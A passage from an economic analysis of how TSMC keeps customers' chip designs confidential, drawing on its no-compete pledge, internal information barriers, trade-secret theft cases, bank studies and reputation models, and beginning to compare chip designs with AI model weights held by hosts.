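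The two causes are now nearly impossible to separate, because each has strengthened the other. The pledge helped TSMC attract customers who would have hesitated to have a competitor make their chips. Their orders kept its factories full and paid for better equipment, and its engineers learned more about the process from each design. The better process then attracted more customers. Part of TSMC's technical lead may therefore result from the pledge, even if customers who sign today are thinking only about the technology.

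This record supports a weaker version of the first premise, which credits TSMC's safeguards as well as its technology for its customers' trust. Staying out of the chip business probably helped TSMC win customers when it had little else to offer, and it makes them more comfortable now. The record doesn't show that they would stay if Samsung or Intel made better chips for the same price, and Qualcomm's behavior suggests that many wouldn't.

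A supplier's pledge not to compete with its customers may affect what they tell it more than whether they buy from it. A chip designer that has to use a rival's factory can send the finished layout file and say as little as possible about its future plans.

### How Arm became a competitor

Arm, a British company, designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies, which build them into their own chips. Nearly every smartphone uses one of its designs. In 1991 Robin Saxby, Arm's first chief executive, set the rule that it wouldn't compete with its customers. Babbage (2026) recalls in *Arm Makes Chips!* that Saxby used to say Arm would make chips "over my dead body".

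In September 2020, Nvidia agreed to buy Arm for $40 billion. In December 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, sued to stop the sale. Many of Arm's licensees compete with Nvidia, and the Commission argued that Nvidia would have both the ability and a reason to withhold Arm's technology from them. It also argued that licensees would stop trusting Arm and share less information with it if Nvidia owned it. Licensees routinely told Arm about products they were developing because they needed its help to design and test them, and because Arm wasn't a rival chipmaker. Nvidia gave up the purchase in February 2022, before a court ruled on these claims.

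Four years later, Arm began competing with its customers even though Nvidia had not bought it. On March 24, 2026, it announced its first chip, a data center processor called the Arm AGI CPU. Meta helped develop the chip and will be one of the first to use it. OpenAI, Cloudflare and several others have also agreed to buy it, and TSMC makes it. The Commission had expected Nvidia's purchase of Arm to harm competition in markets that included processors for cloud companies.

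Arm's move into chips put it in "more direct competition with some of its own customers", according to City AM's *Arm moves into chips as boss says firm will deliver silicon*, but most of them responded politely.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among more than 50 companies that publicly supported Arm's plan to make its own chips, according to TelecomTV's *Arm flexes its chip-making muscles (with Meta’s help)*. Nvidia, Amazon and Google also praised the chip in recorded messages at the launch, but none of them committed to buying it, according to RecentlyHeard's *Arm Is Now Making Its Own Chips*.

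Their support may be sincere, since for now the chip competes mainly with Intel's and AMD's. They also have little choice, because their processors and a great deal of software depend on Arm's instruction set, the basic commands that a processor understands. Moving to RISC-V, a free alternative, would take a large company years.

Arm had a great deal to gain. It expects up to $15 billion in revenue from these processors by 2031, while Babbage estimates that Arm's total revenue over its first 35 years was about $40 billion. In July, Arm was preparing its first shipments for the end of 2026, and it expects to report chip sales as a separate line of revenue only in fiscal 2028, according to Wang (2026), in *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028*.

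Arm also moved toward finished chips in stages. It first licensed single processor cores and later offered larger, ready-made sections of a chip, so a finished chip was a fairly short step. TSMC would have much further to go, and it has less reason to try because its operating profit is already about half of its revenue. Early signs of a change would be a larger stake in GUC or a first complete design for sale.

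Regulators might not be able to stop TSMC from competing with its customers. The Commission could challenge Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm because competition law covers mergers, but a company that develops a new product by itself doesn't normally need permission. Arm's licensees at least learned of its change in time to be more careful about what they told it. They couldn't take back what Arm already knew, and TSMC's customers couldn't take back the layout files it already holds.

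## Keeping rival customers' secrets apart inside one company

TSMC uses an information barrier, a set of rules and access controls that stop one part of a company from learning what another part knows about a customer. The barrier is meant to prevent leaks that TSMC's pledge to sell no chips of its own doesn't, such as a manager letting AMD's plans slip in a meeting with Nvidia.

### The rules and the people who run them

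TSMC calls its system for protecting confidential information Proprietary Information Protection, or PIP. According to TSMC's *Proprietary Information Protection*, the policy covers the company's trade secrets and other confidential information, and serves TSMC and its shareholders, employees, customers and suppliers. PIP therefore protects both TSMC's manufacturing methods and its customers' designs and plans. A leak of the manufacturing methods hurts TSMC directly, while a leaked design hurts the customer first.

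Some of the best-known parts of the system protect TSMC's own methods. Reuters' *TSMC to market system to manage trade secrets, its lawyer says* describes a register, started in 2013, in which TSMC had recorded more than 610,000 pieces of technology and know-how by July 2025. TSMC's lawyer, Fortune Hsieh, said the goal was to keep more technology inside the company and strengthen its competitive advantage.

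According to TSMC's *Information Security*, a committee for proprietary information protection (PIP) and risk reviews the policies every quarter. The chief information security officer chairs it, and its members are the head of the security department and the vice presidents for legal affairs, human resources, research and operations. A second committee, for computer security, meets monthly. The security department reports to a committee of the board every six months. TSMC spent over NT$1 billion (about $32 million) on information security in 2025, or about 0.03 percent of its revenue.

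One sentence in TSMC's annual report contains the rule that matters most to customers, that only authorized staff can access "the engineering and production data of any specific customer". TSMC doesn't publish how many people have that authorization for a typical chip, or who grants it. It also keeps customers apart on its customer website by sorting technical documents by customer code. Between the start of 2025 and February 2026, it closed about 3,100 customer accounts that nobody had used for over a year.

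*How TSMC convinced Apple it would be a trustworthy partner* (Barrett, 2023) reports the physical measures as described by Richard Thurston, formerly TSMC's top lawyer. TSMC isolated the computer networks of its 16 manufacturing sites in Taiwan from one another, so a hacker who got into one couldn't reach the rest. Some factories used printer paper with metal strips that set off a gate at the exit. Thurston thought these protections were the deciding factor in Apple's choice of TSMC. He helped design many of them, so he may overrate their importance, but his account is some of the most direct evidence that secrecy won TSMC a major customer.

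In 2017, TSMC said new employees took a proprietary information protection (PIP) course on their first day and a refresher every year. Suppliers had to sign a confidentiality letter and take a course before entering. Staff who break the rules risk dismissal and prosecution.

TSMC has also loosened some workplace rules to attract and keep staff. Employees told The Information, in *World's Largest Chip Maker Rethinks Security*, that engineers could now wear Apple Watches at work and use company devices for YouTube and Facebook.

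### What auditors check

TSMC has held a certificate under ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, since 2008. Auditors visit every year and repeat the full assessment every three years. The certificate covers customers' design and manufacturing information from mask preparation to storage, but the only production site it names is Tainan, one of several in Taiwan. Such an audit checks that a company has sensible procedures and follows them, but it can't establish that nobody has passed on a secret.

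A stricter standard applies to factories that make security chips, such as those in bank cards. TSMC says Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had certified ten TSMC factories to this standard by February 2024. These certificates are good evidence of protection against theft and tampering, but much weaker evidence of what a company's own managers may do with customers' information.

Some customers also check TSMC's security themselves. In 2023, TSMC answered security questionnaires from 21 customers and passed reviews by six. It had 528 customers that year, so most apparently relied on the certificates, their contracts or TSMC's reputation. The six may well have included some of the largest customers, which have the most to lose and the staff to carry out a review.

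### Separate teams for rival customers

TSMC's published descriptions of its safeguards offer little support for the claim, common among commentators, that it gives competing customers separate teams so that the engineers who work on Apple's chips never see Qualcomm's. The claim may still be true. In its annual report, TSMC mentions "a dedicated customer service team" that acts as a customer's main point of contact, but that could mean one team for each customer or one department for all of them, and TSMC doesn't mention keeping teams apart. Thurston didn't mention separate teams to Barrett either, although they would have been an obvious thing to mention when explaining how TSMC won over Apple.

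The claim may partly come from a similar rule for customers. Chip engineers report that a chip design company that uses two foundries has to keep two separate engineering teams, because each foundry's contract forbids leaking its process to the other. That rule protects the foundries' secrets from each other, but it doesn't show how a foundry organizes its own staff.

Complete separation would be difficult. TSMC can give each large customer its own sales staff and its own engineers to check the layout file. But the engineers who run the production machines work on a process that many customers share, and when they find out why one customer's chips are failing, they apply what they learn to everyone's chips. Customers want this because it gives all of them more working chips. Wei and his deputies must also know every large customer's plans to decide how much capacity to build. A realistic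 barrier therefore keeps design files within small groups but lets knowledge of orders and production problems spread more widely.

### The known leaks

In August 2025, TSMC disclosed that employees had stolen secrets about its 2-nanometer process, then its newest. The case began with Chen Li-ming, an engineer who had left TSMC for the Taiwanese branch of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with manufacturing equipment. According to Taipei Times' *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC* (2026), he wanted to help his new employer improve its etching machines and win more of TSMC's orders.

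From August 2023 he asked former colleagues to open confidential files on their work laptops, and he photographed the screens. They met in a TSMC meeting room, at two of the engineers' homes and in a Japanese-style pub, according to *高院駁回上訴 台積洩密案判刑定讞 前工程師發監* by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no right to enter the database he wanted, so he borrowed the username and password of a colleague who didn't know what Chen was doing, according to *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026) by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社.

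TSMC told CNBC that its monitoring had identified the problem early, according to The American Bazaar. TSMC reported the case to prosecutors in July 2025, nearly two years after the first photographs. In July 2026, Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the engineers' last appeals, and their sentences were ten, six, three and two years, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Tokyo Electron's branch had to pay NT$100 million (about $3 million) to TSMC and NT$50 million to the state.

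All the secrets described in the case were TSMC's own. The same is true of other cases that reached prosecutors or courts:

- In 2018, prosecutors charged a former employee with copying secrets of the 28-nanometer process for a company in mainland China.
- In November 2025, TSMC sued Wei-Jen Lo, a former senior vice president who had joined Intel. Thubron, in *TSMC sues former VP for allegedly taking trade secrets to Intel*, reports that TSMC saw a high probability that he would pass on its secrets. Intel's chief executive denied any wrongdoing.
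- In July 2026, prosecutors charged a former deputy manager with copying 21 confidential documents, in a case linked to a Chinese company that analyzes chip materials, according to James (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*.

In September 2021, TSMC fired seven employees at once for violating its "core values", Taipei Times (2021) reported. Some local media said the seven had leaked information about customers' orders, while others attributed the firings to their private investments or working hours. TSMC said only that they worked in different departments and were fired for different reasons. Outsiders still can't tell whether any customer's information got out.

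In November 2026, a hacker offered to sell personal data on TSMC's current and former employees for three bitcoin, or about $200,000. The seller claimed to have 46,000 records, according to TechRadar's *TSMC confirms cyberattack and data breach*. Greig (2026), in *TSMC confirms employee data breach tied to cloud service provider*, reports that TSMC said the data matched what it kept with an outside cloud company. TSMC also said that it had found no evidence of a break-in to its own systems and that the data was unrelated to its customers. In this case TSMC was the cloud company's customer, and the cloud company failed to protect its data.

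### Why a clean record is weak evidence

No court case or confirmed report shows that TSMC has leaked a customer's design in nearly four decades of manufacturing thousands of products. This record is reassuring, though less than it first appears to be.

A leak becomes public only if somebody notices it and decides to talk. Customers can seldom detect one, a rival that received the information would be unlikely to reveal it, and TSMC would have a strong incentive to settle the matter quietly. If outsiders heard about one leak in ten, there would be about a 59 percent chance that none of five separate leaks became public.

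The 2-nanometer case suggests that TSMC is slow to detect leaks even when it has a lot to lose. The files involved were among its most valuable, and two of the engineers opened them on company laptops, yet the scheme ran for almost two years. TSMC may watch its customers' files just as closely, but it would lose less if someone photographed them.

TSMC's official reporting doesn't settle the question either. In its annual report for 2025, the year it discovered the 2-nanometer theft, TSMC says that no material security incident caused it financial losses or affected its operations. That could be true even if a leak had cost a customer a great deal, as long as it cost TSMC nothing.

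The clean record is much better evidence against regular leaks than against isolated ones. If TSMC had routinely passed AMD's plans to Nvidia, many people at both companies would have known, and some of them would since have changed jobs or fallen out with their employers and might have talked. A single remark about a launch date could easily have stayed hidden.

### A buyer for the secret in the same company

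A dishonest pure-play foundry that wanted to make money from AMD's plans would have to approach a buyer, such as Nvidia, and reveal enough to prove that the information was worth paying for. Nvidia's managers would then have evidence that could ruin the foundry, and they would know that their own plans might be for sale next. The two companies would also have to disguise the payment.

A supplier with its own competing products avoids these difficulties. Its product division can use the information to change a price or a launch date, and profit through ordinary sales. Few people need to know, and they all work for the company that benefits.

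Economists have studied this problem mainly in connection with mergers between suppliers and their customers. Hughes and Kao (2001) gave an early formal treatment in *Vertical Integration and Proprietary Information Transfers*. Allain, Chambolle and Rey developed the argument further in a working paper on innovation and in *Vertical Integration as a Source of Hold-up* (2016). Applied to chips, it runs as follows:

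1. Two equally good foundries compete to serve two chip designers. Competition keeps the foundries' prices low, so each designer keeps most of the profit from its inventions.
2. The first foundry merges with the first designer. It now gains if that designer can copy the second designer's inventions.
3. The second designer expects this and becomes wary of the merged foundry, even if no leak has happened. Say it fears losing $50 million from a leak.
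4. The independent foundry can now charge the second designer up to $50 million more before the merged foundry becomes the better choice.
5. The second designer keeps less of the profit from its inventions, so it invests less in them. The merged company's own designer faces a weaker competitor.

An ordinary supplier loses money when customers distrust it, so it has good reason to build a strong barrier around their secrets. A supplier that has merged with a competitor of its customers also loses their orders, but its product division gains from their higher costs. If that gain is large enough, the company may do little to earn their trust. If it earns far more from supplying rivals than from its own products, it has a much stronger reason to protect their secrets.

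In *Vertical Integration and R&D Information Flow*, Milliou (2004) asked whether society is better off with a barrier to leaks. In her model, leaks hurt the outside company and discourage its research, but they help the integrated company with its own research, so the overall effect on consumers can go either way.

### What happened at banks

Banks have had this problem for decades. A bank that lends to a company sees its confidential forecasts, while another part of the same group may trade the company's shares or manage funds that own them. Insider-trading laws prohibit the traders and fund managers from using what the lenders know, and banks use information barriers and compliance staff to keep the two groups apart. Researchers can test these barriers because share purchases leave a record, unlike looking at a rival's design.

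In *Information Flows within Financial Conglomerates* (2008), Massa and Rehman compared banks' loans with the shareholdings of mutual funds in the same financial groups. After a bank lent to a company, the group's funds tended to buy more of that company's shares, and these purchases did unusually well. A wish to please an important client wouldn't explain the good returns. Massa and Rehman suggested that information about borrowers reached the funds through informal contacts, which access controls on files can't stop.

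In *Institutional Stock Trading on Loan Market Information*, Ivashina and Sun (2011) studied investment firms that both lend to companies and trade shares. When a borrower renegotiates a loan, its lenders receive private information. The trades that firms made in a borrower's shares after taking part in such a renegotiation beat other managers' trades by about 5.4 percent a year.

*Know Your Customer: Informed Trading by Banks* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2022) combined German regulators' records of individual trades with a register of loans. Banks that lent to a company tended to buy its shares in the two weeks before good news and bet against them before bad news, even when the news was unscheduled. They closed these positions soon afterwards. Expertise in the borrower's industry couldn't explain the pattern.

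*Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets* (Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu, 2012) found little evidence that investment banks' trading clients profited from the banks' connections to companies. The studies that did find leaks report averages, so they don't show that any particular bank's barrier failed, and nobody can count the leaks that barriers prevented.

Still, the evidence suggests that some barriers leaked even though traders risked prison and regulators could inspect their trades. A foundry or an AI host that builds competing products would usually face less outside scrutiny. The comparison is closest for information that someone can pass on in a sentence, such as a launch date or a large order. To move a layout file or a model's weights between divisions, someone has to copy them deliberately, and access controls can block and record copying more easily than a conversation.

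### What a barrier adds

At a company that doesn't compete with its customers, the barrier mainly has to stop individuals from acting against their employer. Senior managers want it to work because the company would lose customers over a leak and gain almost nothing. TSMC's response to the 2-nanometer theft shows how forcefully such a company can act when its interests are at stake. It investigated its own engineers, dismissed them and took the evidence to prosecutors. A barrier makes theft harder and riskier, but it can't make up for careless management.

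When a foundry's parent company sells products that compete with its customers' products, the people who protect customers' secrets work for owners who would profit from a breach. Intel's plan for a foundry subsidiary had this weakness. A security department can catch a junior engineer who opens the wrong file, but it is less likely to stop a senior executive who asks how a customer's project is going. The executive may have a legitimate reason to know, since someone has to divide production capacity between the customer's orders and the company's own.

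Such a barrier is still worth having. It forces more people to cooperate in a breach, gives honest employees a rule to cite when they refuse to take part, and can leave access logs for a court to examine. But customers must largely trust that the barrier is strong, unless an outsider can inspect it, as regulators sometimes require after a merger, or encryption prevents the supplier from reading the files.

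## Reputation and mutual dependence as guarantees

Courts can do little about a leak that nobody discovers. Williamson (1985) argued in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* that companies govern their dealings mainly through private arrangements rather than the courts. The simplest of these relies on the prospect of more business, because a supplier that betrays a customer may lose orders for years.

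### When honesty pays

Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, described agreements that no outsider polices. Each side breaks off only if it would gain more by doing so now than the present value of what it expects from continuing (what those future gains are worth today, after a discount for the wait).

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, applied similar reasoning to sellers who promise high quality. They assumed that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and that when a seller cheats one buyer, all the others hear of it and leave. A seller may still break the promise if competition pushes the price down to its costs, because it would make no profit on future honest sales and so loses nothing when buyers leave.

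Buyers therefore have to pay more than cost. Klein and Leffler called the extra "protection money", because the seller keeps receiving the premium only while it deals honestly. They traced the idea to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earned more than other equally skilled workers because people trusted them with precious metals.

In practice, a betrayal may stay hidden, and some customers may stay even if they learn of it. A simple version of the condition allows for both. Let V be the present value of the supplier's future profit, q the chance that customers find out about a betrayal, and f the share of the business that the supplier then loses. An honest supplier expects V. A supplier that betrays a customer gains an amount G at once, but on average loses q × f × V of its future profit. It therefore keeps faith when

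G < q × f × V

In Klein and Leffler's case, q and f both equal one, so the seller risks its whole future every time it cheats.

### The calculation for a foundry

Suppose TSMC earned its 2025 profit of about $55 billion every year forever, and investors discounted future profit at 10 percent a year. The present value of that profit, V, would be $55 billion divided by 0.10, or $550 billion. If customers had an even chance of discovering a betrayal, and TSMC would lose half its business if they did, the expected loss would be a quarter of V, or $137.5 billion. Betrayal would have to bring in more than that to be worthwhile, and TSMC's entire revenue in 2025 was $122 billion.

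These assumptions are only illustrative. Nobody knows q or f, and the answer changes a great deal with them.

| Chance of discovery (q) | Share of business lost (f) | Value of future profit (V) | Betrayal pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1/2 | $1,100 billion (profit grows 5% a year) | $275 billion |
| 1 in 2 | 1/2 | $550 billion | $137.5 billion |
| 1 in 2 | 1/2 | $275 billion (20% discount rate) | $68.75 billion |
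| 1 in 10 | 1/2 | $550 billion | $27.5 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 1/10 | $550 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1/10 | $550 billion | $55 million |

The $137.5 billion would shrink to about $85 billion if customers needed five years to move to another foundry, as Wei estimates, and TSMC lost no profit until then. But TSMC's costs would fall proportionally less than its sales, because a half-empty fab costs nearly as much to run as a full one. If TSMC had lost half its revenue in 2025 and saved nothing on costs, its operating profit would have fallen from about $62 billion to about $1 billion.

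The guarantee looks strong against a large, deliberate betrayal, even if discovery is unlikely. Suppose a rival offered $1 billion for a customer's next processor design, and TSMC would lose half its business if the sale were discovered. TSMC should refuse unless it thought the chance of discovery was below about 1 in 275. The guarantee is much weaker against a hint about a launch date, given over dinner to please a customer. The gain may be only a few million dollars, but the chance of anyone tracing the hint is close to zero.

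Klein and Leffler's theory best fits faults that buyers notice. Their example is the taste of a hamburger, which a court would struggle to measure but a diner can judge immediately. A court could easily condemn the leak of a chip design, but the customer may never learn of it. TSMC's reputation may therefore be better evidence of good service than of how well it keeps designs secret.

In Acquired's podcast interview *TSMC Founder Morris Chang* (2025), Chang recalled that Apple's Tim Cook told him in 2011 that Intel didn't know how to be a foundry. The interviewers brought up Intel's conflict of interest as a maker of its own chips, but Chang thought Cook was instead talking about responding courteously to every request, including the crazy ones. AppleInsider's *Trust fall* (2026) likewise attributes Intel's loss of Apple's business to Apple's greater trust in TSMC, but a customer can have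 this kind of trust in a supplier while knowing very little about how it handles secrets.

### Many customers who can all leave

Losing a single customer may hardly hurt a large supplier. TSMC's ten largest customers provided 76 percent of its revenue in 2024, and more than 500 others provided the rest, averaging roughly $40 million each. If TSMC betrayed one of those smaller customers and only that customer left, f would be about one part in 2,000. With V at $550 billion and an even chance of discovery, the betrayal would be worthwhile for any gain above about $130 million. If half the business left in sympathy or alarm, that threshold would be about a thousand times higher.

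A medieval ruler who promised foreign merchants safety could rob one of them and still collect taxes from the rest. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that merchant guilds made such promises believable by allowing merchants to respond together when one was robbed. If so, rulers should have encouraged the guilds, because they wanted merchants to believe them. Trade grew after the guilds formed, which is evidence against the competing explanation that they were cartels, since cartels should have reduced trade.

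TSMC's customers have no guild to organize a boycott, and a boycott agreed among competing companies might break competition law. But they may not need to coordinate. If TSMC sold AMD's chip designs, Qualcomm and Broadcom would each have reason to worry about their own, and each could decide separately to send TSMC fewer designs. Ten companies provide so much of TSMC's revenue that a handful of such decisions would do serious damage.

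But a foundry's customers are also rivals. When one of them leaves during a shortage, the others can take its wafers, so they may be glad to see it go. A customer that received a rival's stolen plans has even more reason to stay with the foundry.

A big customer could also push a foundry to betray its other customers. MacRumors' *Nvidia Overtakes Apple as TSMC's Biggest Customer* (2026) reports analysts' estimates that Nvidia would bring TSMC about $33 billion in 2026, or 22 percent of TSMC's revenue. If Nvidia threatened to take its orders elsewhere unless TSMC showed it a rival's plans, TSMC would keep the profit on those orders by giving in. At present that threat would be hard to believe, because no other foundry could take over all of Nvidia's production.

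### Customers who cannot leave

The same lack of alternatives weakens every customer's threat to punish TSMC. *Apple-TSMC*, a SemiAnalysis study (Kundojjala, Wong et al., 2026), concludes that by 2020 Apple could no longer leave because no other foundry could make its main processors in the numbers it needed. It reports that 30 to 40 percent of the chips from Samsung's 3-nanometer process worked, compared with more than 80 percent at TSMC. Redesigning and retesting Apple's chips for another foundry would cost an estimated $2 billion to $5 billion, and Apple would have to sell inferior products for two or three years.

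Suppose Apple learned that a leak had cost it $1 billion. Leaving the foundry would cost several times as much, so Apple would probably complain, demand compensation and stay, unless it expected more leaks. For any wrong that costs a customer less than leaving would, f could be close to zero. A shortage has a similar effect, because other buyers are waiting for any wafers that a departing customer gives up.

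TSMC's technical lead thus has two opposite effects on the guarantee. It lets TSMC charge high prices, which raises V, but it also keeps customers from leaving, which lowers f. Customers of a foundry with ordinary technology can go elsewhere, but the foundry earns so little from them that it may not mind losing them.

Customers have the most power before they commit. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) examined the danger that one side of a deal will exploit the other once the contract is signed. Ellingsen (2026) shows in a bargaining model that a supplier with competitors has less reason to haggle for better terms than a monopolist, because it risks losing the deal. A chip designer can make two foundries compete for its business while it is choosing a production process, but not easily once its engineers have spent two years fitting a design to TSMC's process.

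A second supplier would restore some of that power, and several customers are now looking for one. According to IBTimes UK's *Samsung Foundry Wins Trust Over Intel as Clients Eye Taylor Facility Shift*, a second source was largely theoretical until demand for AI chips outran TSMC's capacity. CNews' *TSMC не справляется. Его крупнейших клиентов переманил аутсайдер мировой микроэлектроники* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, Google, Tesla and Qualcomm among Samsung's customers. It reports that AMD went to Samsung mainly because TSMC had so little spare capacity, and that Samsung is expected to make some of AMD's future server processors.

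These companies didn't go to Samsung to punish TSMC, but a company whose engineers already work with Samsung can move more designs there faster than one starting from nothing. Samsung's gains may therefore make TSMC's promises more believable, even though Samsung sells chips of its own.

### The investment TSMC made for Apple

A supplier can also make its promise more believable by investing money it will lose if the relationship ends. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, compared such investments to hostages. They have to be irreversible and specialized. A machine that makes parts for only one customer is a good hostage, unlike a delivery van, which the owner can sell or use for someone else.

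TSMC's best-known investment of this kind was for Apple. In November 2010, Jeff Williams of Apple came to dinner at Chang's home and asked TSMC to make Apple's processors. Chang had expected to offer the 28-nanometer process, which was nearly ready, but Williams wanted 20-nanometer chips. TSMC had planned to go straight from 28 to 16 nanometers and didn't have enough researchers to develop both new processes at once. Williams also proposed a gross margin of 40 percent for TSMC, which was already earning 45 percent.

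Chang agreed to supply half of what Apple wanted. He rejected Williams's suggestion that TSMC stop paying a dividend, and borrowed billions of dollars instead. When Acquired's interviewers called this a bet-the-company move, Chang agreed, but said he hadn't expected to lose. Kundojjala and colleagues date the commitment to 2013 and put it at $10 billion. Taipei Times reported in 2017 that Williams put it at $9 billion and said 6,000 people had worked around the clock to get the Tainan factory running in 11 months.

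With that much money at stake, TSMC had a strong reason to treat Apple well, but the investment also made TSMC dependent on Apple. Chang had counted on converting 80 to 90 percent of the equipment to the 16-nanometer process to make Apple's next chips. Then he learned that Apple had placed its first orders for that generation with Samsung, which had skipped 20 nanometers and got ahead. Chang, who described the news as a real shock, emailed Williams at once. Williams flew to Taiwan the following week and promised that Apple would buy from TSMC as soon as its process was ready.

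Chang recalls that TSMC eventually got most of Apple's orders for that generation, but Kundojjala and colleagues report that Samsung had more than 60 percent of them in 2015. Either way, TSMC had only Williams's word to rely on during the months in between.

Apple had taken a risk too by ordering all the processors for its new iPhones and iPads from TSMC. A failure in Tainan would have left it without phones to sell. In later years Apple placed hundreds of engineers at TSMC's headquarters and timed its yearly product launches around TSMC's new processes. Intel could have made a similar commitment, but Kundojjala and colleagues say its chief executive, Paul Otellini, turned Apple down because he thought the orders were too small to justify the low margin and Apple's demands.

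Capacity built for one customer becomes a weaker guarantee of the supplier's good behavior when other customers could use it. TSMC's fabs for Apple were a strong guarantee while nobody else could have filled them. Now Nvidia and others would take any capacity Apple gave up, and Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple to use less than half of TSMC's 2-nanometer output, the first time in a decade that it won't dominate a new process. Losing Apple's orders would still hurt TSMC, because they are predictable and help pay for new fabs, but TSMC has much less to lose from a quarrel than it did in 2014. Apple, however, still couldn't move its main processors to another foundry quickly.

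TSMC still depends on its customers as a group. It spent more than $41 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and a modern fab is of little use for anything except making chips. Klein and Leffler regarded such investments as collateral that a seller forfeits if its buyers leave. This collateral protects a single customer only if others would leave too.

### When the future is worth too little

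The condition fails when V is small, and V is smallest for a supplier that is about to close. Klein and Leffler described an extreme case in which everyone knows the last year a firm will trade. The firm has no reason to be honest in that year because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for high quality. The firm then has no reason to be honest the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present.

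An uncertain ending is much less damaging. Suppose TSMC had a 10 percent chance each year of going out of business. With a profit of $55 billion and a 10 percent discount rate, V would fall from $550 billion to about $250 billion, and the threshold in the main example would fall from $137.5 billion to about $62 billion. That is still large compared with the value of a chip design.

A struggling foundry is a greater worry because it has less future business to lose. When GlobalFoundries stopped developing smaller transistors in 2018, it could expect less business from customers who needed the newest chips, but it still held its customers' designs. Its other customers still gave it a reason to protect them. But if customers begin to doubt a supplier's future and move their orders, the supplier has even less business to lose, and its promises become less believable. Intel's warning that it might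 stop developing advanced processes could raise such doubts for a customer deciding whether to send it a secret design.

Even a supplier with a long and profitable future may break its promise if a single gain is large enough. A pure-play foundry has limited gains from stealing a design, because it has to find a buyer and newer chips overtake the design within a few years. Arm had much more to gain, relative to its size, from making its own chips. An AI host that can use a tenant's model itself may also have far more to gain than a foundry.

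### Managers with shorter horizons

A company may have $550 billion of future profit to protect, but the person who decides whether to leak a secret owns very little of it. The risk of losing that profit may therefore fail to deter staff, even if it deters the company. For example, an executive might earn a $5 million bonus for winning a contract with the help of a leak. If the leak came to light five years later, the executive might have retired, and the loss would fall on shareholders and new managers.

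The usual reply is that companies can make managers' own wealth depend on the long-term share price. If the executive held $50 million in the company's shares, and a scandal would halve their price, an even chance of discovery would mean an expected loss of $12.5 million, well above the bonus. This works only if the executive has to keep the shares until the truth is likely to come out. That can take a long time, so the company might need to restrict sales for years after retirement.

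The model is also too pessimistic about people. Many managers care about honesty, contrary to Klein and Leffler's assumption, and a large betrayal usually needs help from several people, any of whom could refuse or report it.

TSMC's dispute with Nvidia shows that a foundry's response to a customer's complaint can depend on who runs it. In the late 2000s, too many of the 40-nanometer chips that TSMC made for Nvidia and others were faulty. TSMC's chief executive at the time accepted his quality staff's view that TSMC wasn't to blame, and offered Nvidia nothing. Chang, then chairman, returned as chief executive in 2009, mainly because of a dispute over layoffs. He spent about half of his first month on Nvidia's complaint, then went to the home of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and offered more than $100 million. He gave Huang 48 hours to decide, and Huang accepted.

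Both men ran the same company and had the same future business to protect, but only Chang was willing to pay to protect it. He told Acquired that every chief executive claims to worry about the long run, but "in truth not everyone does". His account may flatter him, since it comes from his own memoirs and interviews.

A board can replace a chief executive who puts the company's reputation at risk, but only if it learns of the risk in time. It is less likely to find out about a leak in time than about faulty chips.

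## How model weights differ from chip designs

Whether foundries' safeguards would also protect model weights depends on how much work a dishonest supplier would have to do to profit from what it stole. Profiting from a stolen chip design could take months or years of work, while an AI host could put a tenant's weights to use within the hour.

### From a stolen layout file to a profit

Suppose TSMC wanted to profit from the layout file of Nvidia's newest processor. The quickest way would be to run extra wafers with the masks it already has and sell the chips secretly. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) lists such overproduction among the dangers of an untrusted foundry. The chips would have the same specifications as the originals, though perhaps without the same testing. Making them would take about 120 days, the typical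 time for 2-nanometer chips according to van Gerven's *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (2025). TSMC would then have to find buyers who wanted thousands of AI processors, didn't ask where they came from, and could run them without Nvidia's help.

Selling a competing chip under another name would be harder. An exact copy would work only with Nvidia's software, so the thief would have to understand the design well enough to change it. A foundry can extract the netlist, a list of the logic gates and the connections between them, directly from the layout file, while an outsider has to strip a finished chip layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. But a netlist is hard to interpret. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, note that engineers often call it a "sea of gates".

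*Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023) shows the work involved in reverse engineering a chip. Researchers recovered the algorithm that controls the iPhone 7's vibration motor from a small programmable chip, vastly smaller than a leading AI processor. Although they were experts in reverse engineering, they needed a signal-processing specialist to understand what they had found.

To use a different factory, the thief would also have to adapt the design to that factory's process. Lu Dai of Qualcomm calls this work labor-intensive and "not a small job" in SEMI's *Qualcomm's Lu Dai on Bridging the Silicon Divide*.

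The layout file also leaves out the software, which is the most expensive part of the product, so the thief would have to write its own. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates that a large 2-nanometer chip costs $725 million to develop, including about $314 million for software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Manufacturing is expensive too, at a reported $30,000 per 2-nanometer wafer, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025).

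Once the chip goes on sale, the original designer can buy one and take it apart. Specialist laboratories do this routinely. Heise online's *Surprise* reports that a teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910B processor showed that TSMC had made it, although US rules bar TSMC from working with Huawei and analysts had assumed the manufacturer was China's SMIC. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the laboratory TechInsights later found TSMC components in the next model as well.

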